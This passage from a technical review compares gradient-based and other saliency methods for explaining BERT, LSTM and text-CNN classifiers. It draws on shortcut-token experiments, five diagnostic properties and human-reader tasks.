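| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
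| BERT, gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

On BERT, the norm was excellent and gradient × input was poor, but on the LSTM gradient × input was better. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input directly past the layer. When two tokens are planted, a precision near 0.5 can mean that a method usually finds one and ranks the other far down. For the LSTM on the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go an average of 26 words down the norm's ranking to find both tokens of the context shortcut.

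These results are strong evidence about BERT and the LSTM, but Bastings and colleagues did not test a CNN. In the two-filter network, the norm can easily miss a shortcut. Suppose someone plants a token with the embedding (0, 8) after "superb". Filter A now pools "superb" and the token, with a response of 5.8, and the token contributes 4.0 of that. Gradient × input ranks the token first. The norm ranks it third, behind "superb" and "slow", because it ignores the size of the embedding.

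Anyone repeating the experiment on a one-layer text CNN would have to change the shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues let the two tokens stand up to 50 places apart, but a filter of width 5 can't detect the order of tokens that far apart, and max pooling discards their positions. The CNN can't learn the context shortcut either, because its linear final layer adds up the filters' contributions and so can't make one token count only when another is present elsewhere in the text. Both shortcuts become learnable if the tokens always fall within one window. Without this change, the accuracy check would reveal the problem, because the CNN would not get close to 100% on the planted texts.

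Natural shortcuts are harder to use as a test, because nobody can be sure which texts contain them or whether the network relied on them. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, looked for them by grouping film reviews by their five highest-ranked words. They ranked the words by gradient norm, following the results for BERT. Of 2,500 reviews that BERT classified as negative, 245 contained a numerical rating such as "3 out of 10". In one of five groups, 98% of the reviews contained such a rating, and that group held half of the 245. Grouping by word statistics instead of gradients didn't separate them. The same approach could be useful with a text CNN, where a filter of width 4 can cover the whole phrase "3 out of 10", but the gradient norm would need testing on CNNs first.

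### Five diagnostic properties

The broadest comparison to include a text CNN is the one by Atanasova and colleagues, who scored explanation methods on five properties:

- Human agreement measures how high the ranking places words that annotators marked.
- Confidence indication measures how well the scores predict the network's confidence.
- Faithfulness is a deletion test that masks 10% more of the words at each step, starting from the top of the ranking, and measures the area under the performance curve.
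- Rationale consistency measures whether two networks with similar activations on a text also get similar saliency maps.
- Dataset consistency makes the same comparison between two texts in one network.

They used sentence pairs from e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweets. For each gradient method they tried two ways to reduce an embedding's numbers to one, the mean and the norm. For gradient × input, the norm means the length of the list of products, not the length of the gradient alone. The CNN's results for gradient × input were:

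| Property | Better | Mean: pairs, films, tweets | Norm: pairs, films, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | higher | 0.435, 0.121, 0.736 | 0.580, 0.113, 0.774 |
| Confidence indication, error | lower | 0.110, 0.071, 0.090 | 0.140, 0.130, 0.114 |
| Faithfulness, area | lower | 47.1, 62.1, 64.5 | 31.6, 49.2, 35.9 |
| Rationale consistency | higher | 0.136, 0.331, 0.002 | 0.816, 0.585, 0.495 |
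| Dataset consistency | higher | 0.171, 0.319, 0.024 | 0.399, 0.428, −0.076 |
| Average, rescaled from 0 to 1 | higher | 0.576, 0.662, 0.613 | 0.881, 0.759, 0.636 |

The norm has the higher average on every dataset, but the average combines tests that measure very different things. Human agreement measures plausibility. The two consistency tests check whether maps change when activations change, as a faithful method's maps should, but a method could pass both and still rank the wrong word first. Only the deletion test directly checks whether the top-ranked words affected the prediction.

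The mean's success at indicating confidence follows from the mathematics of the network. The test adds up, over all the words, the difference between a word's scores for the predicted class and for the other class. With two classes and $d$ numbers in each embedding, the mean of gradient × input gives

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i\cdot(\nabla_i S_1 - \nabla_i S_2) = \frac{S_1 - S_2 - \text{biases}}{d}$$

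where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient at word $i$. Apart from the biases, this is the difference between the class scores, which determines the probability. Atanasova and colleagues predict confidence from the sum with logistic regression, so they are close to recomputing the network's own output. A sum of norms can't do this, because it adds evidence against the class to evidence for it. The mean's low error is thus a sign that the attributions add up correctly, but it doesn't show that they rank the words well.

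### The conflict over the norm and the dot product

The mean of gradient × input ranks words the same way as the dot product. Yet the dot product was among the better methods in the pointing test on CNNs, while the mean was among the weaker ones in the diagnostic study. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that smoothing caused the mean's weaker results, but it can't have, because averaging doesn't change the ranking and even the consistency tests use rank correlations.

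A more likely explanation is that the mean keeps signs and the norm discards them. The scores for the plain gradient support this. In Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test on tweets, its mean and norm versions gave almost the same area, 35.70 and 35.67. When Bastings and colleagues kept the signs in the average, the LSTM's precision for a single planted token in short film reviews was 0.28 with the mean and 0.95 with the norm. So Atanasova and colleagues probably averaged absolute values for the plain gradient, perhaps without intending to. Captum, a widely used attribution library, returns absolute gradients by default, while its gradient × input function, as documented, multiplies the input by the gradient. With software like this, the mean and the norm are both unsigned for the plain gradient, but for gradient × input the mean is signed and the norm is not.

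On the sentence pairs, the norm version of guided backpropagation gave the same area as the norm of the plain gradient, 34.16, so the guided step seems to have changed little. But the mean version of guided backpropagation gave 47.68, close to the 47.06 for the mean of gradient × input. Averaging does a lot of harm to signed values but none to unsigned ones.

A sign helps in the pointing test, where a method has to find evidence for the predicted class and misses if it picks "slow" instead of "great" for a positive prediction. The sign can lower agreement with human annotators, which depends on the whole ranking, because a signed score puts words that count strongly against the class at the bottom. If annotators marked some of those words, the signed score is penalized for ranking them low, while the norm is not.

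The deletion results are harder to explain, because masking the strongest evidence for a class first ought to favour signed scores. On tweets, the mean of gradient × input gave an area of 64.5. The CNN's F1 score on the unmasked tweets was 0.73, so it must have stayed at about 0.64 on average as words were masked. Occlusion did only slightly better (61.2), and Shapley values (64.7) and LIME (65.8) did slightly worse, although all three work by removing words and measuring the effect. Four such different methods are unlikely to have all failed to find words whose removal mattered. Deletion tests by Arras and colleagues on another text CNN also gave the opposite result.

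We would expect high areas like these if the masking began with words that counted against the correct class. This could happen if the program ordered the words by another class's scores or reversed the scores' signs. Either mistake would affect a norm much less. The published description gives the masking order only as decreasing saliency, without naming the class, so this remains a guess. Still, the deletion results are too strange to be good evidence against signed scores on a CNN.

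The norm of the products also calls for care because it can change even when the network's scores don't. Suppose one word has the embedding (2, 0) and the gradient (1, 0), while another has (1.41, 1.41) and (0.71, 0.71). Both words contribute 2 to the score, but the norms of their products are 2 and 1.41. If we rotate the embedding space by 45 degrees and adjust the filters to match, the network computes the same scores, but the two words swap norms. The rotation doesn't change the dot product or the norm of the gradient.

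Neither study tested the absolute value of the dot product. Doing so would have shown whether the norm did better because it ignores the sign of a word's total or because it prevents cancellation within the word. The pointing test is the more relevant of the two for finding a text CNN's evidence for a class, and it supports the signed dot product. The absolute value is a reasonable way to find influential words, whether they count for or against the class, but it would need to be tested separately.

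### Three tasks for human readers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked whether explanations of a text CNN help people do something. They tested nine methods on Amazon product reviews and on abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics:

- In task 1, people saw a text with the evidence highlighted for two networks, one of them deliberately worse, and chose the more reasonable network.
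- In task 2, they saw only the top three pieces of evidence from a confident prediction and guessed the class.
- In task 3, they saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the predicted class and probabilities, and guessed the true class.

A right answer scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 otherwise, and wrong answers scored the same amounts below zero. Half the texts in each task were ones that the networks had misclassified. Paid online workers judged the reviews, three to a question. Students and graduates with relevant backgrounds judged the abstracts, one to a question. The average scores were:

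| Method | Task 1: reviews, abstracts | Task 2: reviews, abstracts | Task 3: reviews, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02, −0.12 | 0.12, 0.29 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00, −0.03 | 0.13, 0.26 | −0.02, −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |
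| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.21, 0.26 | −0.03, −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.23, 0.38 | 0.05, 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07, −0.03 | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Decision trees, phrases | −0.05, −0.13 | 0.64, 0.51 | 0.10, −0.11 |

The decision trees imitate the layers after pooling, and the explanation consists of the windows that a tree used. LIME was clearly the best method in task 2, followed by Grad-CAM-Text and the trees. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think that Grad-CAM-Text did well because it keeps Grad-CAM's ability to separate evidence for different classes. On reviews that the network had misclassified, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.66, while LRP phrases scored 0.08. The scores depend on the network's behaviour, because people had to guess the network's class even when it was wrong. But task 2 is a better test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a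 method could get full marks by listing typical words for the predicted class, whether or not the network had used them.

Presentation also affects the scores. The single-word and phrase versions of LRP give each word the same relevance, yet on the abstracts the single words scored 0.26 and the phrases 0.44. Even random phrases scored 0.29, slightly more than LRP's single words, because a phrase gives a reader more information. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend showing the top words from LRP and DeepLIFT in context.

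In task 1, Grad-CAM-Text had the highest average on reviews, but it was not significantly better than random highlighting, and the workers hardly agreed with one another. LRP and DeepLIFT phrases helped somewhat on abstracts that both networks had classified correctly. Workers tended to prefer the network with more highlighted text, and some marked a network down for phrases that ran across the end of a sentence. Both habits can hide a real difference between networks. A faithful map of a poor network might look reasonable simply because it highlights more, and max pooling does not depend on sentence boundaries.

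In task 3, people usually gave the same answer as the network, whether it was right or wrong, so positive and negative scores nearly cancel in the averages. Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.51 on correctly classified reviews and −0.42 on misclassified ones. Random phrases scored 0.54 and −0.55, so much of the effect probably came from showing people the predicted class and its probability.

LRP phrases did best on the abstracts, partly because those given as evidence for wrong predictions were unconvincing. In one case, the network predicted physics with a probability of 0.48 and gave computer science, the correct class, only 0.07. The evidence LRP listed for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", both phrases from machine learning, and the reader confidently chose computer science.
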